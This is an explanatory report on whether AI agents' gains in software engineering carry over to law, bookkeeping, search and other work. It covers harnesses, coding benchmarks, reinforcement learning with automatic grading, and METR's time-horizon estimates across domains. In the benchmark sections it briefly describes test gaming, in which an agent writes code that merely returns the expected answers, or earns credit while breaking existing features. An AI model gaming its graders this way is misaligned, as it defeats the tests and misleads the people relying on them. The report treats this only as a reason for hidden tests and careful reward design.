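# Do software-engineering gains in AI agents transfer to other kinds of work?

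## What would it mean for software gains to transfer?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it stops. Agents can search the web, fill in spreadsheets or draft contracts, but they have improved fastest at software. A coding agent, whose main tools are a command line and a file editor, can now finish some programming jobs that would take a skilled engineer weeks. Researchers disagree about why. The progress may reflect a general ability to complete long tasks, in which case lawyers and accountants should expect agents that can handle similarly long tasks not long after programmers get them. Or it may be specific to software, which offers unusual amounts of code and automatically checkable exercises, in which case much of it could fail to transfer to other work.

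The question is about transfer between domains. A domain is a kind of work, such as software, law or bookkeeping, with its own tools, knowledge and standards of success.

### Agents, harnesses and coding benchmarks

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools and instructions, passes its commands to a computer, feeds back the results and repeats the process. The harness can matter as much as the model. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, recorded a score of 62.7% for an OpenAI model using the foundation's standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9% for the same model using an adapter for the provider's own system. Speed also depends on the harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes a 1.9-fold speed-up on a web-browsing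 benchmark to the new model and an updated harness together. So when an agent does worse at legal work than at programming, part of the gap may come from a cruder legal harness.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a typical coding benchmark, each task gives the agent a repository (a software project's files) and a written request, such as to fix a bug or add a feature. The agent edits the files and submits its work. The benchmark's operators then run tests that the agent never saw, because an agent with access to the tests could write code that returns the expected answers without doing the task.

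Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reproduces an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent must build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Grading the result requires no human judgment. One hidden check compares the new code's answers with the original's on many kinds of network, including empty ones and ones whose nodes link to themselves. Another requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times faster on average.

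Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built its own benchmark because it thinks such exact requests make models look more capable than they are. Its tasks leave more for the model to work out. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when the same bug is also in nearby code, and a good engineer would fix both. Maintainers of open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote a rubric of grading criteria for it. A submission that fails any essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 26.3%. On the benchmark's previous version, the three models had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.5%, respectively.

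Cognition widened the spread between models from seven points to nineteen by changing the tasks and the grading. Scores in different domains also depend on how hard each test is, so an agent that scores 45% on a coding benchmark and 60% on a legal one is not necessarily better at law than at coding. Comparisons across domains need a common unit, and the usual candidate is the time a skilled person would take to do the same task.

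### How training shapes a model

Developers train a model in stages that affect transfer differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of books, web pages and code. This gives it broad knowledge and basic skill in most kinds of written work, so a better pretrained model tends to be better at nearly everything. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and is narrower. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards those that scored higher. A verifiable reward is a score computed by an automatic check, such as a software test, rather than judged by a person or model. An RL environment is a workspace with tasks and a grader. It closely resembles a benchmark, except that the score is used to change the model. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows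 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, RL has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

RL on code might teach a model habits that help with any long task, such as breaking the work up, checking intermediate results and backing out of a failed approach. Or it might teach skills that only help with code, such as reading an error trace or knowing which file usually holds the configuration. Both would raise the model's coding score, so we can't tell from the score alone which it has learned.

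### Where coding agents stand

*MirrorCode* gives a sense of the scale of work that coding agents can handle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed the benchmark with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and announced it in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input and see the output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of test cases, about a third of which the agent has never seen. The harness has only a command line, a text editor, a tool that runs the visible tests and another that submits the finished work. The agent has no internet access, and scoring happens on a separate machine without the original program, so the agent's version can't simply call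 it.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, but the task counts as unsolved under the strict rule that every test must pass. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, across the benchmark, Opus 4.7 solved 56% at launch, GPT-5.5 solved 44%, and no model solved any of the largest programs. Epoch AI puts the leading models of a year earlier at about 30%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

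The models may have partly remembered these open-source programs from pretraining, and that may have helped, but it cannot be the main reason they succeeded. Epoch AI screened for such memory, and agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no memory of and failed on some that they did seem to remember.

For transfer, it matters more that MirrorCode gives the agent a perfect specification: the original program, which it can run at any moment. An agent that works this way for days shows that it can keep a large structure consistent and fix discrepancies. It does not have to work out what a client wants or whether the job is worth doing. A lawyer drafting a contract, by contrast, has no finished copy to compare against. Such results therefore support a claim only about endurance on well-specified work. This also applies to a more recent result. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus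 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions*, Opus 5.5 beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks, where it had up to 12 hours to improve a program that already worked and hidden tests scored the outcome.

### Transfer, prediction and substitution

People who say that coding progress "generalises" may mean any of several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

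**Causal transfer** is the claim that training on software makes a model better at other work. To test it, researchers can measure a model on both kinds of work, train it only on software, and measure it again. The transfer ratio is the gain in the untrained domain divided by the gain in the trained one, both in percentage points. If training raises a model's coding score from 40% to 60% and its score on legal tasks from 30% to 35%, the ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. A ratio of zero means the training didn't change the legal score, and a negative ratio means the training lowered it. The ratio is only a rough measure because, like all benchmark percentages, it depends on the difficulty of the tests, and an easy legal test would show larger gains than a hard one. In this report, "transfer" without qualification means causal transfer.

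**Prediction** means that models that score higher on code also score higher on other kinds of work, whatever the reason. This could be true without any transfer. A company that spends more on pretraining will see all its scores rise, and a company that can afford thousands of coding environments will probably buy legal and financial ones as well.

At first glance, the latest leaderboards suggest that performance on software doesn't predict performance on other work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed by 164 to 167 on the software-only version. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in GPT-6 Astra's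 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It came first on their benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 domains, from chip design to law, but they called it bad at software engineering.

But these comparisons involve a handful of leading models with scores within a few points of one another, so small differences in companies' priorities can change the ranking. Coding scores could still predict the other scores well across the full range from weak models to strong ones. A different order among the leading models also wouldn't rule out causal transfer, since each company adds its own specialised training to whatever carries over. How well coding scores predict also depends on what one is trying to predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own day-to-day work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, including the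 two models at the top of the Capabilities Index.

**Substitution** happens when an agent does non-software work by writing programs. For example, a coding agent asked to match a year of invoices against bank statements can write a short script that pairs them and lists any left unmatched. This is useful even if no gains have transferred, because the agent has turned a bookkeeping task into a programming task. The alternative is computer use, in which the agent operates ordinary programs through the screen, with clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-6 Astra's computer use included an American income tax form, whose arithmetic a script could also do. Substitution stops working when the difficult part of a task is something a program can't compute, such as whether a disputed invoice is genuine.

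A task's subject matter is also distinct from the kind of work it requires. Rebuilding gotree produced a tool for biologists, but all the work was software work, so it is not evidence that the agent could design a biology experiment.

### Two readings of the lead

One interpretation, general autonomy, is that agents have acquired a broad skill at long tasks, which showed first in software. On this view, other domains lag because agents there lack good tools, access to the right files, or the background that an employee picks up in the first months of a job. The rival interpretation, a data-rich specialty, is that the skill consists largely of patterns particular to software, and that agents will improve at other work only as fast as developers assemble data and graders for it.

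| | General autonomy | Data-rich specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between domains | Moderate; they shrink once agents get suitable tools and context | Large where practice data and automatic checks are scarce, even with good tools |
| Growth rates | Similar everywhere, with other work trailing software by a fairly steady interval | Fast where developers build training tasks, slow elsewhere |
| Training experiments | RL on code alone lifts scores on distant work; transfer ratio clearly above zero | RL on code alone lifts little besides code; transfer ratio near zero or below |

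Gaps between domains are the easiest of these to observe and the easiest to explain away. METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provides a good example. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, a job that calls for judgment and has no automatic check. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the resulting designs useful. They also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where models of a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Supporters of the specialty reading can cite the useless designs, while supporters of general autonomy can cite the year's improvement on work that is hard to train for directly. Both have a point, and more results of this sort probably wouldn't change either side's mind.

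Growth rates are more informative, but they can mislead. METR usually measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes with 50% probability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. If other domains follow the same pattern, a field where agents still manage only a few minutes of work could appear to be catching up with software just because its time horizon is passing through the range where longer tasks are barely harder. Time horizons could also grow in parallel without any transfer if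 developers are training on all of these domains at once.

Training experiments avoid that confusion because the experimenter decides what the model practises, which makes them the most direct test of causal transfer. Their results may fall between the two readings. For example, a transfer ratio of 0.3 would mean that a 20-point gain in coding brought a 6-point gain in law without any legal training, and that developers would have to get the rest of the improvement by training on legal work.

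## Why have agents advanced fastest in software?

One explanation for software's lead is that it has plentiful training data and automatic grading. Other explanations have less to do with training. Programmers work almost entirely in text, businesses pay well for software, and the people who build language models are programmers themselves. Progress in other fields depends on which of these mattered most. If it was the huge public stock of code, accountants could wait a long time for equally good agents, because their files are mostly confidential. Agents should advance quickly in any field where someone can write a reliable automatic test of the work if automatic grading was the main cause.

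### Public code that comes with tests

Programmers publish finished programs and the record of how they made them. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, users report bugs in posts called issues, and programmers propose fixes in bundles of changes called pull requests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a model on 27 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with extra emphasis on whole repositories, issues, pull requests and histories of changes, because the company wanted material in which distant parts depend on one another. Law firms don't publish the legal equivalent, which would be every draft of a contract along with the arguments that led to each change.

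The same records supply RL environments. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) sets out how the Chinese developer turned repositories into training tasks:

1. Collect issues together with the pull requests that resolved them. DeepSeek started from millions of pairs and used simple rules and a language model to discard the poor ones. Each surviving pair had a clear description of the problem, a programmer's fix and tests for that fix.
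2. Build a container, a sealed miniature computer system that holds the repository and every library it needs. An agent running on DeepSeek's own model did this job, installing packages and sorting out conflicts between them so that the tests would run.
3. Run the tests on the code without the fix, then with it. At least one test must go from failing to passing, or the tests don't detect the bug. None may go from passing to failing, because then the fix has broken something else.

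Suppose a user files an issue because a calendar program rejects 29 February. A new leap-day test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, while the program's 200 older tests pass on both, so the developer keeps the example for training. The agent then trains on the issue and the unrepaired repository, and the tests grade its fixes.

DeepSeek built tens of thousands of environments this way. Xiaomi's automated setup worked 70% of the time across eight programming languages, and the failures hardly matter because there are so many repositories to choose from.

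Developers can even create training tasks without an issue or existing tests. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents pick a working feature in a public program, delete its code and describe what it did. The agents then ran the original program to find the correct outputs and wrote tests from them. A task qualified only if its tests passed in four fresh containers that had the feature and failed in two that lacked it. This produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 codebases. In effect, any working program can be used to check a reconstruction of it, which is also the idea behind MirrorCode.

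Yet developers don't need enormous numbers of tasks at this stage. Ye and colleagues got better results from 3,000 carefully filtered tasks than from about 8,000 unfiltered ones. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work for the data company Surge AI, used only 1,700 tasks that experts had written for the company. Training on these tasks raised the score of Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, a benchmark that tests adding new features to existing programs.

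The argument that software leads because it has better training data is strongest for pretraining and much weaker for reinforcement learning (RL). Any well-funded field, including law, could commission a few thousand expert-written tasks for RL. But Kimi K2.7 Code could already program well before it trained on any such tasks, and nobody can commission a substitute for the decades of public code used in pretraining.

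### What automatic grading adds

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A task is easy to verify, in his sense, when people agree on what a good solution is and checks take seconds, can run in parallel, closely track real quality, and can rank solutions by how good they are. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. A new diet is easy to propose, but testing it on the population would take years.

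Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key or a set of tests. Open-source programmers had done much of this preparation for their own reasons, long before anyone wanted it for RL. Because the same repositories supply both the training data and the tests, it is hard to separate the data explanation from the grading explanation.

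Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a model can practise in an environment if it can start over, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. A container with tests meets all three conditions, whereas a lawyer can't rerun the same negotiation 1,000 times against the same opponent. For work that a model can't practise, Karpathy expects progress to depend on imitation, which he considers weaker, or on generalisation with "fingers crossed". Such generalisation is a form of transfer, and Xiaomi and DeepSeek both report some of it.

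The score matters so much in RL because the algorithms in these projects learn from differences in score between attempts at the same task. In DeepSeek's version, the model tries a task several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from the score of each attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive result and less likely to repeat what it did in those with a negative one. For example, if a pass counts as 1, a fail counts as 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each fail gets −0.25.

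If all eight attempts fail, the average score is 0 and no attempt differs from it, so the model learns nothing from attempts the developer has paid for. The same happens if all eight pass. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, the chance that all eight get the same result is q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. Mehta and colleagues calculate this as 43% for q = 0.1 and 66% for q = 0.05. At q = 0.01 it is 92%. Pass/fail grading is therefore most wasteful on the hardest tasks, which include most of the long ones.

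Partial credit recovers much of the lost information. Mehta and colleagues set the reward to the fraction of requested checks that an attempt satisfies, so passing 3 of 12 checks scores 0.25. Eight unfinished attempts will then usually have different scores, and the model can learn from the better ones. Partial credit could reward a model for adding new features while breaking old ones, so on repository tasks the reward is zero if any test of existing behaviour fails. When the untrained model failed a DeepSWE task, it typically still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. A pass/fail grade would have scored these attempts the same as ones that passed none.

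Software is easy to grade in parts because its tests are separate small programs, and a computer can count how many pass. Someone could also grade a contract clause by clause, but a person or a model would have to judge each one.

Partial credit isn't essential, though. Ye and colleagues used pass/fail rewards and still raised a different model's score on DeepSWE from 10.0% to 21.7%. They made 32 attempts per task. At q = 0.1, the chance that every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from the task is about 3% with 32 attempts, compared with 43% with eight, but 32 attempts take four times as much compute. They also threw out tasks that a strong model always passed or always failed.

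There are two reasons to be cautious about verifier's law. First, Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and AI has solved them, but he notes that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so this record could hardly contain a counterexample. Second, software's apparent lead may partly reflect how progress is measured, since progress at bookkeeping is harder to see when nobody agrees on how to score it.

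Automatic checks also capture only part of what people want from software. Keles, a programmer who writes about verification, doubts that two people would write identical tests for the same system. An agent can satisfy one person's tests and disappoint the other. This fits Cognition's experience with FrontierCode, where the leading models scored lower when requests left more for them to work out.

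### Search tasks are just as plentiful

A large supply of checkable tasks does not seem to fully explain why agents have advanced fastest in coding. DeepSeek and Xiaomi both trained models on more search tasks than coding tasks, yet agents have advanced less in web search.

| Training tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Web search | 50,275 | 150,000 |
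| General tool use | 4,417 | 50,000 |

DeepSeek also used 5,908 problems in mathematics, logic and data science that the model solved by running code. There were still more search tasks than these problems and the coding tasks combined.

Search questions are easy to write because a developer can start from the answer. DeepSeek picked obscure people, places and things from the web and had one agent explore each and write a question about it. Several other agents then tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept it only if the intended answer passed repeated checks and all the other agents got it wrong.

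Yet coding improved more than search in the last stage of Xiaomi's training, which combined the skills of several specialist models. The main model rose from 67.8% to 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, but only from 42.5% to 45.4% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. The best search specialist scored 51.7% on BrowseComp after learning by imitating examples, without RL. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks differ in difficulty, but it doesn't suggest that the larger set of tasks produced the larger gain.

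One likely reason is that coding tasks are more varied than search tasks. A coding task may involve diagnosis, design, reading someone else's work or repairing damage, and tests can detect the results of all of these. A search task ends in a short answer, and 150,000 of them exercise roughly one skill, so the number of tasks doesn't measure their variety.

The row for general tool use is the closest to ordinary office work, and in DeepSeek's case it is also by far the smallest. DeepSeek had an agent invent these environments, including the data, the tools and a Python function that checks the answer. In one task, the agent must plan a three-day trip with no repeated cities or restaurants. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, lunch and dinner together must cost no more than 350. A program can check all these rules, but not whether anyone would enjoy the trip. Developers who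 build such tasks select the part of the work that, like software, can be checked automatically.

### Text, customers and developers' own needs

Text interfaces make it easy to run this practice on a large scale. Xiaomi's coding agent had three tools, for running commands, replacing text and declaring the job finished, and the company could run more than 10,000 containers at once. Web design was harder to grade. Xiaomi had to open each page in a browser, record a video and have a vision model score the appearance and behaviour. So even within software, developers may not have a simple automatic test when the product is visual.

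Coding is done in text, which helps explain why coding agents are ahead of agents that have to click through ordinary programs. But that can't explain the gap between coding and work such as drafting contracts, which also consists of reading and writing text.

Commercial demand helps explain which checkable tasks developers work on. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy complained that a model that could restructure a 100,000-line codebase would also tell him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away when he wanted to wash his car. That answer is easy to check, so verifiability alone doesn't predict where models do well. In Karpathy's account, models do well where tasks are "verifiable" and "labs care". Code is valuable, so developers build environments for it, but they skip many others that would be just as easy to build.

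Karpathy gave chess as an earlier example. OpenAI's models became much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributed to someone at the company adding a large amount of chess data to pretraining. He was relying on something he had read online, so the example is only suggestive. DeepSeek's comparison of late-2025 models provides firmer evidence. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 scored similarly on SWE-bench Verified (77.2% and 74.9%) but very differently on BrowseComp (24.1% and 54.9%). Different priorities at Anthropic and OpenAI could explain this pattern, although differences in their search tools may also have contributed.

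Demand can't fully explain software's lead either, because businesses would also pay a great deal for reliable legal and financial work. Developers' own needs may have been the deciding factor. AI researchers write code every day, so they notice when a coding agent gets something wrong and can repair a faulty test themselves, whereas they have to hire lawyers for a legal environment. They also benefit directly from better coding agents, which can help produce more training tasks for their successors. DeepSeek, for example, used its own model to set up its coding environments. It is hard to say how much this loop has contributed, because commercial demand would produce the same pattern.

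The loop could also spread gains beyond software. An agent wrote the tools and checkers for DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks, and an agent that programs better should be able to write more elaborate ones for bookkeeping or logistics. Progress in coding would then help other fields even if the transfer ratio were zero, but only after developers had trained models on the new environments.

### Mathematics as a comparison

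Mathematics can be checked automatically, like software, but has few paying customers, so it is a useful test of whether checkability matters more than code itself. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from contest problems that can be checked only with an answer key. A developer can use an answer key to train a model, but the key doesn't help the model with a new problem. Mathematicians can also use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This is closer to a software test, and it works even when nobody knows the answer.

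AI has advanced extremely fast in this setting. Lean's timeline for January 2026 lists a system called AxiomProver solving 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean.

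The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that his own check of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

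Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. A grader that can assess work its users can't understand is ideal for reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test".

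The proof does support the checkability explanation, since there is far less public Lean than public Python and number theory isn't a large market. But a Lean proof is itself code that a computer accepts or rejects, so Claude may have relied on skills it had learned from software. Mathematics in ordinary prose is better evidence because it separates checkability from code. DeepSeek trained a variant of its model only on reasoning tasks, with a reward method designed for proofs, and the variant scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These contest problems were far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, but models clearly can get very good at checkable work that isn't programming.

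Mathematics can't show whether agents advance because their work can be checked automatically or because the problem is completely specified, because mathematics has both. A theorem states everything its proof must establish, just as the original program in MirrorCode determines everything its replacement must do. In a tax dispute, facts may be missing, the client may want something other than what she asked for, and no program can check the outcome. Such work differs from mathematics in so many ways that slow progress there wouldn't prove that the lack of an automatic check was the cause.

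Checking also takes money and effort, even in mathematics. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discusses the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Its author suspects that the factor is very large in theoretical computer science, and that this is why people have formalised few of the field's theorems. Formalising a proof takes less work as the shared library of formalised results grows. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants formalised the prime number theorem and added definitions and intermediate results to the library, where anyone can now use them. Mathematicians could build such a library because they largely agree on what counts as a proof, whereas lawyers have no comparable agreement about what makes a contract good.

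## How long are the tasks agents can finish in other domains?

METR's time horizon converts an agent's scores into hours of skilled human work, so in principle it could compare agents' performance in law and programming even though the two fields' benchmarks have nothing in common. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated page of headline estimates, describes the tasks as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all self-contained, clearly specified and automatically gradable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and it doesn't think an agent with a two-hour horizon on these tasks can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours.

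In spring 2025, the best agents had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, argued that the main reason was probably that time horizons are specific to a domain. Ho cited researcher Tamay Besiroglu's point that the same analysis applied to chess would have given the programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but those programs could only play chess, so a program can have a long horizon in one domain without any ability in another.

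Ho also argued that unreliability and missing context would hold agents back even if their skill transferred fully. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on hour-long tasks succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes and, if the same curve holds, 99% of the time only on tasks of less than a minute. An agent also can't follow up on a conversation it knows nothing about. Slow automation of office work is therefore weak evidence against transfer.

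### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) draws on nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take people. These estimates came from very different sources. The table lists the main ones, with METR's own suite for comparison.

| Benchmark | Work | Source of the human times |
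|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Software and research tasks | Paid professionals' attempts; METR estimated about 24 of 170 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | One researcher's typical practice times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
| Mock AIME | Contest mathematics | The exam's 180 minutes, divided unevenly among its 15 questions |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | The same researcher's own attempts, with 24 of 28 answers correct |
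| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through the screen | Length of demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between driver interventions, converted to time at assumed speeds |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

METR lengthened some of these times to allow for human failure. People succeed at about 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the times by 0.72, which gives the expected total time if people try in turn until one succeeds. It did not adjust the times for its own software tasks, because people often failed those for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as not trying hard enough. The difference may make software horizons look somewhat short compared with the others.

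### Turning a score into a time horizon

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is the slope, which describes how strongly task length affects difficulty. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero, so p is 50%. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by exp(β), or about 1.8 when β is 0.6. For multiple-choice questions, METR also allows for lucky guesses.

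The curve describes an average, and an agent's success rate can vary greatly between tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If METR had scores for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, it chose the values of h and β that best fit them. But many leaderboards publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine two unknowns. There, METR assumed that β was 0.6, roughly the average in its own suite, and adjusted h until the formula's average prediction across the benchmark's task lengths matched the agent's actual score. Only one value of h works, because raising h always raises the predicted score.

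Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person 2 minutes and an agent scores 40%. Its odds of success are 0.4/0.6, and the natural logarithm of that is −0.41. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.68, so the horizon is 0.68 doublings below 2 minutes, or about 1.25 minutes. If the next agent scores 80%, its odds are 4, the logarithm is 1.39, and the horizon is 2.3 doublings above 2 minutes, or about 10 minutes. In this example, doubling the score raises the horizon about eightfold.

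These numbers are close to the real ones for OSWorld. Ho put the median human time at about 112 seconds and the best AI score in spring 2025 at a little over 40%, and expected scores above 85% by the end of that year.

The eightfold rise depends heavily on the assumed slope. If β were 1.2, the same two scores would give horizons of about 1.6 and 4.5 minutes, which is less than a threefold rise. If a benchmark's true slope is twice the assumed one, its true doubling time is twice the estimate. When METR tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, where it had enough data to know that the slope was much steeper than 0.6, the shortcut made progress look faster than it was. The 10-minute figure in the example is also an extrapolation, since the benchmark contains no 10-minute tasks.

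### Horizons in 2025

METR found that AI models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, mathematics and science questions, and that these horizons doubled every two to six months. On METR's own software tasks, the horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled about every four months, which put them in the middle of the group. So software was not far ahead of other intellectual work that has definite answers. But the mathematics and science benchmarks consist of separate questions that a model can answer without taking any actions, so they are weak evidence about long jobs with many steps.

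Horizons for screen-based work, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the leading group but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which would take about 23 months at four months per doubling. The gap may come from inaccurate mouse clicks rather than poor planning. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the agent had planned its steps correctly. METR doubted that this could explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read a web page's underlying structure.

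The similar growth rate is less certain than the gap. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so its estimate of the growth rate depends on an assumed slope of 0.6. If the slope were twice as large, OSWorld's doubling time would be twice as long, but this wouldn't come close to removing a gap of 40 times or more.

Self-driving improved most slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. METR used reports from Tesla owners and counted an hour of driving without the driver taking over as success on an hour-long task. It noted that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo didn't publish the necessary data. The slow growth may therefore be specific to Tesla. Tesla's driving software is also not a language-model agent, so its rate of progress isn't evidence of whether a language model's coding skill transfers.

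METR found at least roughly exponential growth in every domain it examined. It also warned that benchmarks are a favourable sample of work. Their tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve. These benchmarks barely test the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains would catch up or stagnate.

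One of the original paper's main authors returned to these problems in a January 2026 note for METR. By then, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours on software tasks, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. The note also describes a problem with measuring progress outside software in the same way. Anything a computer can grade can become an RL environment, so an automatically graded test has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability. This also applies to automatically graded tests of law or bookkeeping. Once developers start training on similar tasks, scores may rise much faster than agents' ability to do the job.

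### When longer tasks are barely harder

A time horizon is meaningful only if longer tasks are harder for AI, so METR left out benchmarks where more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

Video questions didn't yield a meaningful time horizon, because longer videos were not much harder for the models tested. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. METR suspected that irrelevant footage might be hiding the effect of length, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on another benchmark that gives the length of the relevant clips for each of its 3,000 questions. Longer clips were still barely harder, if at all. A question about an hour-long film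 may require no more steps than one about a short clip, and a person can skip to the right scene.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was also not significantly related to a job's price, although expensive jobs should generally take longer. METR still had no explanation in its January 2026 note. SWE-Lancer is a software benchmark, so the metric can fail even in the domain METR designed it for.

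Ordinary office work may be another exception. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 text-based tasks from the US government's database of occupations. Workers with experience of each task rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. Models reached that level 60% of the time. For a task ten times as long, the success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower. In METR's terms, the slope was about 0.08 per doubling of task length, far below its cut-off of 0.25. Mertens and colleagues also re-analysed METR's software data with their own method and got a slope four times as steep as on the office tasks.

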